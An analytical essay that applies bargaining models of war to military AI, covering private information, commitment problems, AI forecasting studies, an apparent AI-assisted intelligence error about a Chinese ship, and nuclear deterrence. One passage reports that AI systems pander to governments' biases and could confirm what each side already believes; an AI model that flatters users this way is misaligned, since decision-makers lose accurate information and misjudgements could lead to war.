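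Governments can therefore disagree about whether such a campaign succeeded, but the Beta illustration assumes that both sides agree on who won each battle. Suppose A counts each day of heavy bombing as a win because it hit its targets, and B counts the same day as a loss for A because B's government survived. After ten such days, A's estimate is 18/20 and B's is 2/20. The gap has grown from 0.60 to 0.80, and more fighting would widen it further.

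### What China and the United States learn

Other governments study these wars too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe smaller wars as testing grounds for military AI and say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. They expect this to speed up military competition between the great powers. In their view, whether that competition makes war between the great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

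It also depends on whether Washington and Beijing draw the same conclusions. Anyone can read about the number of targets and the school. American forces also have their own records of what Maven recommended and what officers rejected. Iran knows which strikes missed and which decoys worked, and may have told China.

Suppose the two governments begin with the same belief, Beta(5,5), about the probability that such a system will find its target. Washington studies ten cases with eight successes and raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.65. Beijing hears about ten other cases, with three successes, and lowers its estimate to 0.40. If they pooled all twenty cases, both would estimate 0.53. They disagree after watching somebody else's war because each has private information about different cases.

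As with Iron Dome's record, they may also disagree about how far results against Iran would apply to a war between the two of them.

A state that uses its AI in a smaller war reveals more to rivals than it would in an exercise, so Beijing probably understands American targeting better than it did before February. Some of that knowledge will become outdated, because by September the Pentagon was already preparing to replace the models it uses for classified work.

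## Whether AI-enabled intelligence narrows uncertainty

Governments can also use AI to judge how strong their rivals are. Models can search satellite images and intercepted messages, simulate campaigns and forecast what another government will do. If these tools made both sides' estimates more accurate, they would narrow the gap between estimates that rules out a deal.

### Shared simulation

Sarah Kreps makes the hopeful case in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when no government can tell what its rivals' AI can do. She compares this to the early nuclear era, when deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather get through this period quickly, as long as rivals can follow each other's progress through signs such as published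 evaluations and computing use.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Leaders could use it to simulate the economic blowback from sanctions or estimate the chance that a proxy conflict would escalate. Rival governments would keep their own systems but agree on common input assumptions, stress tests and output formats. Kreps thinks rivals with similar forecasts would have a common basis for diplomacy, so she sees uniformity as a virtue here, though people often complain that AI makes media and art more uniform.

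In the bargaining model, it matters more that the two sides' estimates agree than that they are accurate. Governments A and B can still make a deal if both overrate A's targeting system, so even a flawed simulator could help if both trusted it. It would be most useful where they disagree about how wars are won, as in Smith and Stam's model. It would help much less with private information, because if only A has seen its system's trials, A has to enter the results, and B has no more reason to believe them than any other claim A makes. Kreps acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that is transparent may lose out to one that is not.

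She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks this speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. The ambiguous period would be short on his timetable, but governments would have little time to find out when their forecasting systems fail.

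### How well AI forecasts

Language models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a 2024 test of predictions about events that had not yet happened, as Li, Li and Zhou note in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). Models have improved quickly since then, so that result is a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

Forecasting tests use questions whose answers everyone can check later. In bargaining, the most important question is who would win a war between the two sides, and nobody learns the answer if they settle. A model can therefore have an excellent record of forecasting elections and oil prices without giving either government much reason to trust its estimate of who would win.

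Li and colleagues tested models on the war with Iran as it unfolded. They chose 11 moments at the start of the war, between 27 February and 6 March 2026, and gave the models news articles published before each one. The models then answered 42 questions about what would happen next, along with five broader ones.

On the eve of the first strikes, several models' answers described the American build-up as too large to withdraw without a serious loss of credibility. When the researchers asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely. The models also differed over whether Britain would join the war. Gemini gave more weight to opposition politicians' demands for it, while Claude cited the Royal Navy's lack of warships in the Gulf.

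Overall, Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals. This limits the models' usefulness in crisis bargaining, where a government has to decide whether a threat is sincere.

The models' overall judgements rarely differed much, even though rival companies built them and one, Qwen, is Chinese. This gives Kreps some support. But the models were all given the same articles, whereas Washington and Beijing would give their systems different secret information.

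The study has two weaknesses as a test of foresight. The researchers chose the moments in hindsight, as turning points, so a model inclined to predict escalation would look accurate. The models may also have received news from after the dates being tested. One answer listed under 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's Supreme Leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. This might have happened because news sites often update articles after publishing them.

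### Deception and judgement

Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that states can use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors and the models that interpret them, so better AI could increase uncertainty instead of reducing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, claimed to have tracked more than 100 American warships within days from ship and flight data. US officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications. Even if the claim is true, a navy that knows about this kind of tracking can broadcast false positions.

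Fakes also make people doubt genuine evidence. Defense One (2026) reported in August that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credited AI with speeding up intelligence enough to allow missions that were impossible a few years ago. He also warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. If he is right, a state that releases real footage of a new weapon will convince fewer people than it once would have.

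*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) argues that AI makes prediction easier, but that decisions also require good data and human judgement about what the data mean and which outcomes matter. As prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more valuable, and they also become better targets for an enemy. In Iran, for example, a model could count the sites destroyed, but people still had to judge whether the campaign had succeeded.

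Each government might also have a system that confirms what it already believes. Brundage notes that current AI systems readily pander to human biases, and Kreps accepts that governments could make existing misperceptions worse if they treated a model's output as neutral truth. Even a small bias could rule out a peaceful deal. Suppose A gives itself a 0.60 chance of winning, B puts A's chance at 0.45, and war costs each side 0.10. Both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.55. If each side's system shifts its estimate by 0.05 in that side's favour, A will accept no less than 0.55 and B will concede no more than 0.50, so no deal satisfies both.

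### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The error was in a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but the operation did not go ahead.

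The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, both repeat CNN's account, so they do not confirm it independently. The accounts also differ on who made the mistake. Ruberry writes that a chatbot misidentified the cargo, while The Straits Times attributes the error to an analyst whose report AI had helped prepare.

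*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) gives more detail, but it is a Substack post that campaigns against AI targeting and also relies on CNN. In its account, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot that combined public cargo data with secret intercepts, then used AI again to present the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error. According to the post, the Pentagon did not comment, and the ship's name and actual cargo remain undisclosed. The headline says the United States almost "struck" the ship, but the text describes a planned boarding.

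The only public evidence is one news organisation's account, which relies on anonymous sources. The claim that the error "almost started a war" is one source's opinion about what a boarding would have led to.

If the account is accurate, AI made Washington more confident in a false belief. Beijing could easily have found out what was on the ship, but a Chinese denial would have carried little weight, because China would have denied a real shipment too. Presenting the claim in a finished report may have mattered as much as the chatbot's mistake, since officers would normally assume that someone had checked such a report. The error concerned China's conduct, not its military strength, but the same process could produce a false report about a weapon.

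### Better intelligence for one side

Accurate intelligence can also make war more likely, because it often reaches only one government. In the earlier ultimatum example, S makes the low offer, which only a strong D refuses, whenever it thinks D is less than 60 percent likely to be strong. Suppose S acquires an AI system that correctly identifies D as strong or weak 80 percent of the time.

| Chance that D is strong | Risk of war without the system | Risk with the system | Risk if the system were always right |
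|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| 65% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

In the first row, S would have gambled on the low offer even without the system. The system usually detects when D is strong, so S avoids most of the wars. The second row works like the earlier skirmish example. S would have made the safe offer, but now it gambles whenever the system labels D weak, and the label is sometimes wrong.

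The system in the second row still raises S's average payoff from 0.50 to about 0.56, so a government could sensibly buy intelligence that makes war more likely. Publishing the system's reading would not change these figures, because D already knows its own strength and only has to decide whether S's offer is better than war.

### Learning one's own strength

Publicity matters more when D does not know its own strength. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to learn its strength, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests, before its rival makes an offer. The rival does not see whether the state investigated or what it found. AI could make this learning cheaper by simulating battles or analysing the records of past exercises.

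In the earlier case, D's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and war costs each side 0.10. If D has not studied its forces, it values war at 0.35 on average. If S knew that D had not studied them, S would offer exactly 0.35 and D would accept.

But this offer also gives D the strongest reason to look. D is indifferent between accepting it and fighting, so any good news about its prospects in war would change its decision. Half the time D would find that war is worth more than 0.35, by 0.075 on average, so looking is worth 0.0375 to it. If S assumes that D has looked, S's best offer is 0.40, which reduces the value of looking to about 0.017. If D must give up an amount between these two values to look, it looks only some of the time, and S cannot be sure whether it has.

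| Cost of learning | How often D learns | S's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Never | 0.35 | 0% |
| 0.03 | About 90% of the time | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.01 | Always | 0.40 | 33% |

In this example, cheaper self-assessment moves the two states from certain peace to a substantial risk of war. The risk is highest, at about 43 percent, when learning has just become worth paying for. It then falls as learning gets cheaper, because S becomes more confident that D is informed and therefore makes a larger offer.

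If S could see the results too, it would offer whatever war was worth to D, and they would never fight. But D would rather keep the results secret, which is another obstacle to shared simulation. When D always learns the results and keeps them secret, it gets about 0.42 on average before paying for the study, compared with 0.35 if S sees them.

Once S has made an offer, private learning by D can also prevent a war. Suppose D's chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If S believes D has studied its forces, S's best offer is only 0.30, because a slightly higher one would persuade too few additional types of D to accept. A D that has not studied them values war at 0.40 and will refuse, but a D that has will accept one time in three, when it finds that war is worth less than 0.30 to it.

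Gibilisco and colleagues also find that greater initial uncertainty about relative strength never lowers the risk of war in their model, whereas greater uncertainty about D's costs sometimes does. They cite Tchaouchev's study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that early uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict and that later battlefield demonstrations reduced it by bringing states' beliefs closer together. Both sides can see what a cannon does in battle, which is not true of a secret AI assessment.

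### Learning what the prize is worth

AI could also help a government estimate what it would gain by prevailing, such as the value of a strait minus the cost of holding it. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter 2026) studies this kind of information in a model where two sides escalate until one concedes or a disaster outside their control occurs. Conceding is worth 1, prevailing is worth 1 plus the prize's value to the winner, and disaster is worth 0.

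If the two sides start out alike and both learn more about how much they value the prize, peace becomes more likely, even though neither learns anything about the other. A side that discovers the prize is worth little to it concedes early, while one that discovers it is worth a lot holds out longer. The early concessions have the larger effect because a single concession ends the contest. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, full knowledge of its own value raises the chance of peace from 80 to 87 percent. If the value can be as high as 10, the chance rises from 29 to 53 percent.

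Hotlines and better early warning do not change these figures if they only make disaster less likely at each stage, because both sides respond by escalating further. The model leaves out bargaining, since neither side can offer to divide the prize. It also covers only what each side would gain, so it does not show what happens when AI improves estimates of who would win.

Better information promotes peace less dependably when only one side gains it. If both sides start out equally informed, a small improvement in one side's knowledge raises the chance of peace by about half as much as the same improvement for both. But if they start out unequally informed, improving one side's knowledge can lower that chance. In one example from Sorokin and Winter, the value of the prize again ranges from 0 to 1. One side knows exactly what the prize is worth to it, and the other knows little more than the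 average value. The poorly informed side gives in almost at once, and peace is nearly certain. If it became as well informed as its rival, it would sometimes hold out, and the chance of peace would fall to 87 percent.

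## Arguments that private information explains few wars

Two governments can study the same evidence and still disagree about who would win a war. Kirshner, a political scientist, argued in 2000 that experts with the same public facts often make different predictions, so secrets are probably not the main source of disagreement. In later work, he adds that states are uncertain about what will happen next even when they understand each other's intentions, and that they interpret this uncertainty through their memories of their own history.

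Military AI fits his argument well. Delaney and the reader who disagreed so widely about superintelligence were both working from public arguments.

Ordinary disagreement of this kind could prevent a deal. Suppose expert estimates of A's chance of winning are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and each government trusts one expert at random. If war costs the two sides a total of 0.20, A's estimate will exceed B's by too much for a deal one time in eight, although neither side is hiding anything. Equally often, B's estimate will exceed A's by that much, which makes a deal easier. Without secrets, then, experts' disagreements regularly prevent deals only if each government tends to pick experts who are optimistic about its chances. If both governments averaged all the experts' estimates, the gap would disappear.

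An expert's opinion can also be private information. If B's generals sincerely think that A's targeting system will fail, A cannot tell their opinion from a bluff, even if they formed it by reading newspapers. B could show A its internal studies, but A would wonder which ones B had left out. Ignorance that both governments share still leaves settlements that both prefer to war. The uncertainty Kirshner describes therefore causes this kind of war only when governments draw different conclusions from it, which some theorists would describe as differing priors.

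### Whether anyone could predict these wars

Kirshner (2015), in *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative*, also complains that scholars of international relations value prediction above explanation. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if uncertainty causes war, nobody can predict which crises will lead to war. The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables don't explain.

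He reasons that a rational state uses everything it knows when it makes an offer. If it knows that its rival is strong, it offers more, and the rival's strength no longer causes a war. The state cannot adjust its offer for what it does not know. Its guesses are right on average, so war happens when it underestimates its rival's strength in a particular case. If anything visible beforehand distinguished that case from the others, the state would have noticed and made a better offer.

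Gartzke illustrates this with Fearon's game of dividing $100. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which costs A $20. B's cost is secret and could be anything up to some limit. Gartzke has A make the offer that an average B would just accept, and concludes that war and peace are equally likely. This is not generally A's best offer. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, an average B would accept as little as $25, but A does better by offering $35, which B refuses only 30 percent of the time. Gartzke's main point still holds, because A cannot tell whether B will refuse.

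He considers private information the most important rationalist explanation and does not conclude that it rarely causes war. Lake and Wan accept unpredictability as one of its corollaries. His own argument limits what evidence can show. If two states with secret AI systems went to war, historians could not blame the secrecy just because it existed, since other pairs of states with the same secrets would have stayed at peace.

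Researchers can still study the risk of war across many cases. A change in A's beliefs that raised the chance of refusal from 10 to 30 percent would matter, even if nobody could say which crisis would end in war. Gartzke also accepts that someone with access to both sides' secrets might be able to predict wars. Historians sometimes get that access later, which is how Bas and Schub could study secret alliances.

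### Rivals who know each other too well

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information is a poor explanation for some wars. In most models of hidden strength or resolve, war would not occur if both sides were fully informed, because each state would rather concede enough to satisfy its rival than fight, however much that took. For example, if A would win with probability 0.7 and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, A expects 0.56 of the prize from war and will settle for that much. B keeps 0.44 by conceding it, but expects only 0.24 from war.

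Powell points out that in 1939, by contrast, better information brought Britain closer to war. In the years before, Britain and France had made larger and larger concessions to Hitler because they did not know how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood him and more willing to fight. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, considered Hitler's apparent wish to annex land in the east and wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

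Powell agrees that Germany can be seen as the uninformed side in 1939. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had some reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. But by the summer of 1940 Germany could hardly doubt Britain's willingness to fight, and it still launched an all-out air offensive and planned an invasion.

He also doubts that private information can explain long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side should know the other well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Only 13 of the 78 wars between states fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted three years or more, though these were among the most destructive. Fearon and Jin's model weakens this objection, because a state may need years to learn its enemy's strength if it can do so only by waiting to see whether the enemy collapses.

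Powell instead explains war by the commitment problem, which he thinks also accounts for disputes over things that states cannot divide. Two states that want the same throne could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. They don't, because the loser could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

### A two-year example

The commitment problem is the main alternative to private information as an explanation of how AI could cause war. Suppose A and B both want a territory that is worth 1 each year for two years. B holds it now and would win a war this year with probability 0.95. Next year A will deploy an AI system that raises its chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.5. Both governments know all these figures. War costs each side 0.10, and the winner keeps the territory for the rest of the two years.

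If B attacks now, it expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.10, or 1.80. If it waits, it keeps the whole territory this year, worth 1. Next year A will value war at 0.40 and accept no smaller share, so B can keep at most 0.60. Waiting is worth at most 1.60 to B, so B attacks.

Both would be better off if A promised to take only 0.10 next year. B would get 1.90 instead of 1.80, and A would get 0.10 instead of the zero it expects from being attacked. But next year A could get 0.40 by threatening war, and B knows that A would do so. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about rising and declining states in general.

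| A's chance next year | Cost of war to each side | B's payoff from attacking now | B's best payoff from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.60 | War |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.90 | Peace |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.75 | Peace |

The two governments never disagree in this example, so the left side of the disagreement condition is zero. Inspections, demonstrations and shared simulations would change nothing, because B is already right about A's strength.

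The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell shows that when the dispute has no end date and both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is how much its chance of winning will fall in one step and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A fall of 60 points in a single year would meet the condition, but three annual falls of 20 points would not, because the rising state could compensate the declining state at each step. In this model, fast progress in AI can therefore lead to war even if everyone can see it.

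Gartzke questions how fighting could solve a problem that comes from broken promises, and why states that foresee how the war will end do not agree to that outcome beforehand. He argues that if no agreement is possible, they face a fight to the finish, which most will avoid because of the losses it would bring. He also suggests that the rising state could compensate its rival in advance.

However, if B wins a war now, it may destroy A's system or take away A's ability to build another, which a promise cannot do. Making concessions in advance would solve the problem if the rising state had enough to give. In the example, A has nothing to give this year because B already holds the territory. A could offer B a copy of the system to keep the balance from shifting, but B would have to trust that the copy was as good as the original.

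Delaney ranks commitment problems above private information as a cause of war on the way to superintelligence. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore these penalties. Its rivals might welcome a share of the wealth from superintelligence if they could be sure of getting it. This ranking depends on how likely such an advantage is. The case for the ranking does not require superintelligence, though, since in the example A only catches up with B.

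### Iraq and the fear of a hidden programme

In many real crises, the declining state does not know whether a shift in power is coming. The best-known recent case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States feared that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction, but found after the war that he had none.

Lake had long supported bargaining theory, but in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) he argues that it cannot fully explain the Iraq War. He agrees that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. But he thinks private information was not an important obstacle to a settlement, because the misinformation on both sides was self-inflicted, with each government forming "self-deluding beliefs and expectations". The Bush administration considered Saddam uniquely evil, so no promise from him would have been enough. Lake also says the theory leaves out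 domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it, both of which contributed to the war.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reply that rational states could have fought this war. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in a weapon that will take time to arrive. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and there is no war. War becomes possible when the rival might miss the investment. It becomes more likely as detection gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the cost of preventing it.

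They use this to explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. Washington expected an easy victory over Iraq, whereas North Korea could have inflicted heavy damage with conventional weapons. Because this threat already left the United States with few good options against North Korea, nuclear weapons would also change less there. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because the attacks made American leaders less confident of detecting a threat in time.

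In the two-year example, suppose A's system is secret and B puts the probability that A is building it at r. If A is not building it, B keeps the whole territory next year. Waiting is therefore worth 2 − 0.4r to B, while attacking is still worth 1.80, so B attacks if r is above 50 percent. If the system would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 instead of 0.5, B attacks if r is above 25 percent.

A's decision depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose that building the system costs A 0.10 and that B cannot see whether A has built it. If A never built it, B would never attack, so A would be tempted to build. If A always built it, B would always attack, so A would waste its money. In equilibrium, A builds half the time and B attacks three times in four, so half of B's attacks hit a state that has built nothing. The example shows how hidden information and the commitment problem can combine,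 since A would not start a programme that B could see, and B would not mind the programme if A could promise not to exploit its strength. The figures are extreme because B has no intelligence at all.

Lake answered that there was little uncertainty in Washington by 2003, because nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq had an active programme. Debs and Monteiro disagree, and say officials simply could not rule one out. In the example, B attacks whether r is 60 percent or 100 percent, so we cannot tell from the war which account is right. But the difference would matter to anyone trying to prevent such a war, because a clean inspection might reassure a government that was 60 percent sure, while a government that was certain would probably conclude that the inspectors had missed something.

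Lake also finds it puzzling that Saddam did not do more to prove his innocence. He thinks Saddam had several audiences and wanted Iran and Iraq's Shiite majority to keep believing he might have the weapons. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, suggests a related reason, which is that Saddam believed inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also let it undermine his regime, for example by revealing to his enemies at home that he was unarmed. If so, Saddam's silence was rational, partly because a promise by Washington not to use inspections this way would have been another that nobody could enforce.

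Lake's point about postwar costs is harder to answer. Suppose B in the example expected war to cost it 0.10, but the real figure was 0.30. B would attack whenever r was above 50 percent, although at the real cost attacking would be no better than waiting even if r were 100 percent. Debs and Monteiro's model takes the expected cost as given and cannot explain why a government would get it so wrong. Lake and Wan note that scholars have since added leaders' incentives, public opinion and advisers to bargaining models, but still see doubts about rationality as the major challenge to the theory.

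If other states suspected a government of secretly training a powerful military model, that government would have much the same problem as Saddam. It could open its known data centres to inspection, but it could not easily prove that it had no others, or that it had not used the computers for something else the week before.

### When war costs more than the prize

All of these explanations become weaker as the cost of war rises. Once the two sides' total cost reaches pH − pL, disagreement about A's strength alone cannot rule out a deal. Because pH and pL are probabilities, their difference is at most 1, so a total cost equal to the value of the whole prize is always enough. Suppose A is certain that its AI guarantees victory, B is certain that A will lose, and war costs each side 0.50. Each side then values war at 0.50, so they can still split the prize evenly.

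High war costs reduce the risk of war but do not eliminate it. In the ultimatum model, when war costs each side 0.50, a strong D that would win with probability 0.6 still rejects any offer below 0.10, while a weak D would accept an offer of nothing. S risks war by offering nothing if it thinks D is less than 9 percent likely to be strong. When war cost each side 0.10, that threshold was 60 percent. High costs also discourage preventive war. In the two-year example, B stops attacking once the total cost reaches 0.40.

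Nuclear weapons can raise the cost of war far above the value of most prizes. Suppose a conventional war over territory would cost each side 10 percent of the territory's value, and nuclear escalation would add a cost to each side of 20 times that value. If both sides think the chance of escalation is at least 2 percent, their combined expected cost is at least the territory's full value, and disagreement about AI-enabled military power cannot prevent a deal.

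In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI will not let a state escape nuclear retaliation. The state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The enemy could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Missile defence would face similar countermeasures, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the US population, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

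He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win such a crisis even if its army is weaker. If he is right, hidden resolve matters more there than a hidden AI advantage on the battlefield.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that expected its rival to gain an invincible weapon might attack first, even if the weapon could never work. Mueller thinks this would most likely be a preventive attack on AI development. But he does not assume that Beijing would want one, since China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

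Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later, after it has improved, which is a reason to expect mistaken beliefs. He also expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident their weapons would survive a first strike.

When both governments believe the same exaggerated claims about AI, they still agree with each other, but both expect a larger shift in power than will occur. In the two-year example, suppose A's system will raise its chance of winning only to 0.2, but both governments expect 0.5. B attacks to prevent a shift that it could easily have accepted. Mueller therefore advises whoever leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate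 it to attract investment.

### Limited attacks and wars without nuclear weapons

Fearon's argument is about invading or conquering a nuclear-armed state. He accepts that AGI could help a state take less important territory from a nuclear power, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces in the region early on. In the nuclear calculation above, disagreement could again prevent a deal if leaders thought the chance of escalation was well below 2 percent. A secret AI advantage might lead them to think so if they expected it to bring victory before the other side could escalate.

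AI could also make leaders more cautious. Fearon expects it to help armies break into each other's computer systems, so that no commander could be sure a complex operation would work. If both sides had this problem, he thinks war might become slightly less likely, because starting one would be riskier. He also guesses that AI will favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them.

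Mueller worries more about small attacks on a rival's AI programme, such as sabotage, cyberattacks or assassinations. The victim may not know who was responsible, and a threat of nuclear retaliation for a damaged data centre is hard to believe. The two-year example shows why such attacks are tempting. If B could stop A's secret programme with a raid that cost B 0.02 and carried no risk of escalation, the raid would be worthwhile whenever r was above 5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a full war. A 2 percent chance of a wider war costing B 5 would raise the raid's expected cost to 0.12 and the threshold to 30 percent. B's decision would then depend heavily on its estimate of a small risk that nobody can measure well.

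Most states have no nuclear weapons, and in many wars their losses would be much smaller than the value of what they are fighting over. An AI advantage could still lead two such states to war, either by ruling out a deal if it is hidden or by provoking a preventive attack if it is visible. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects early users of AGI to make similar gains. Azerbaijan's success shows that new weapons can shift the odds between such states, but not that private information helped cause the war. That depends on what Armenia knew about the drones before the fighting began.
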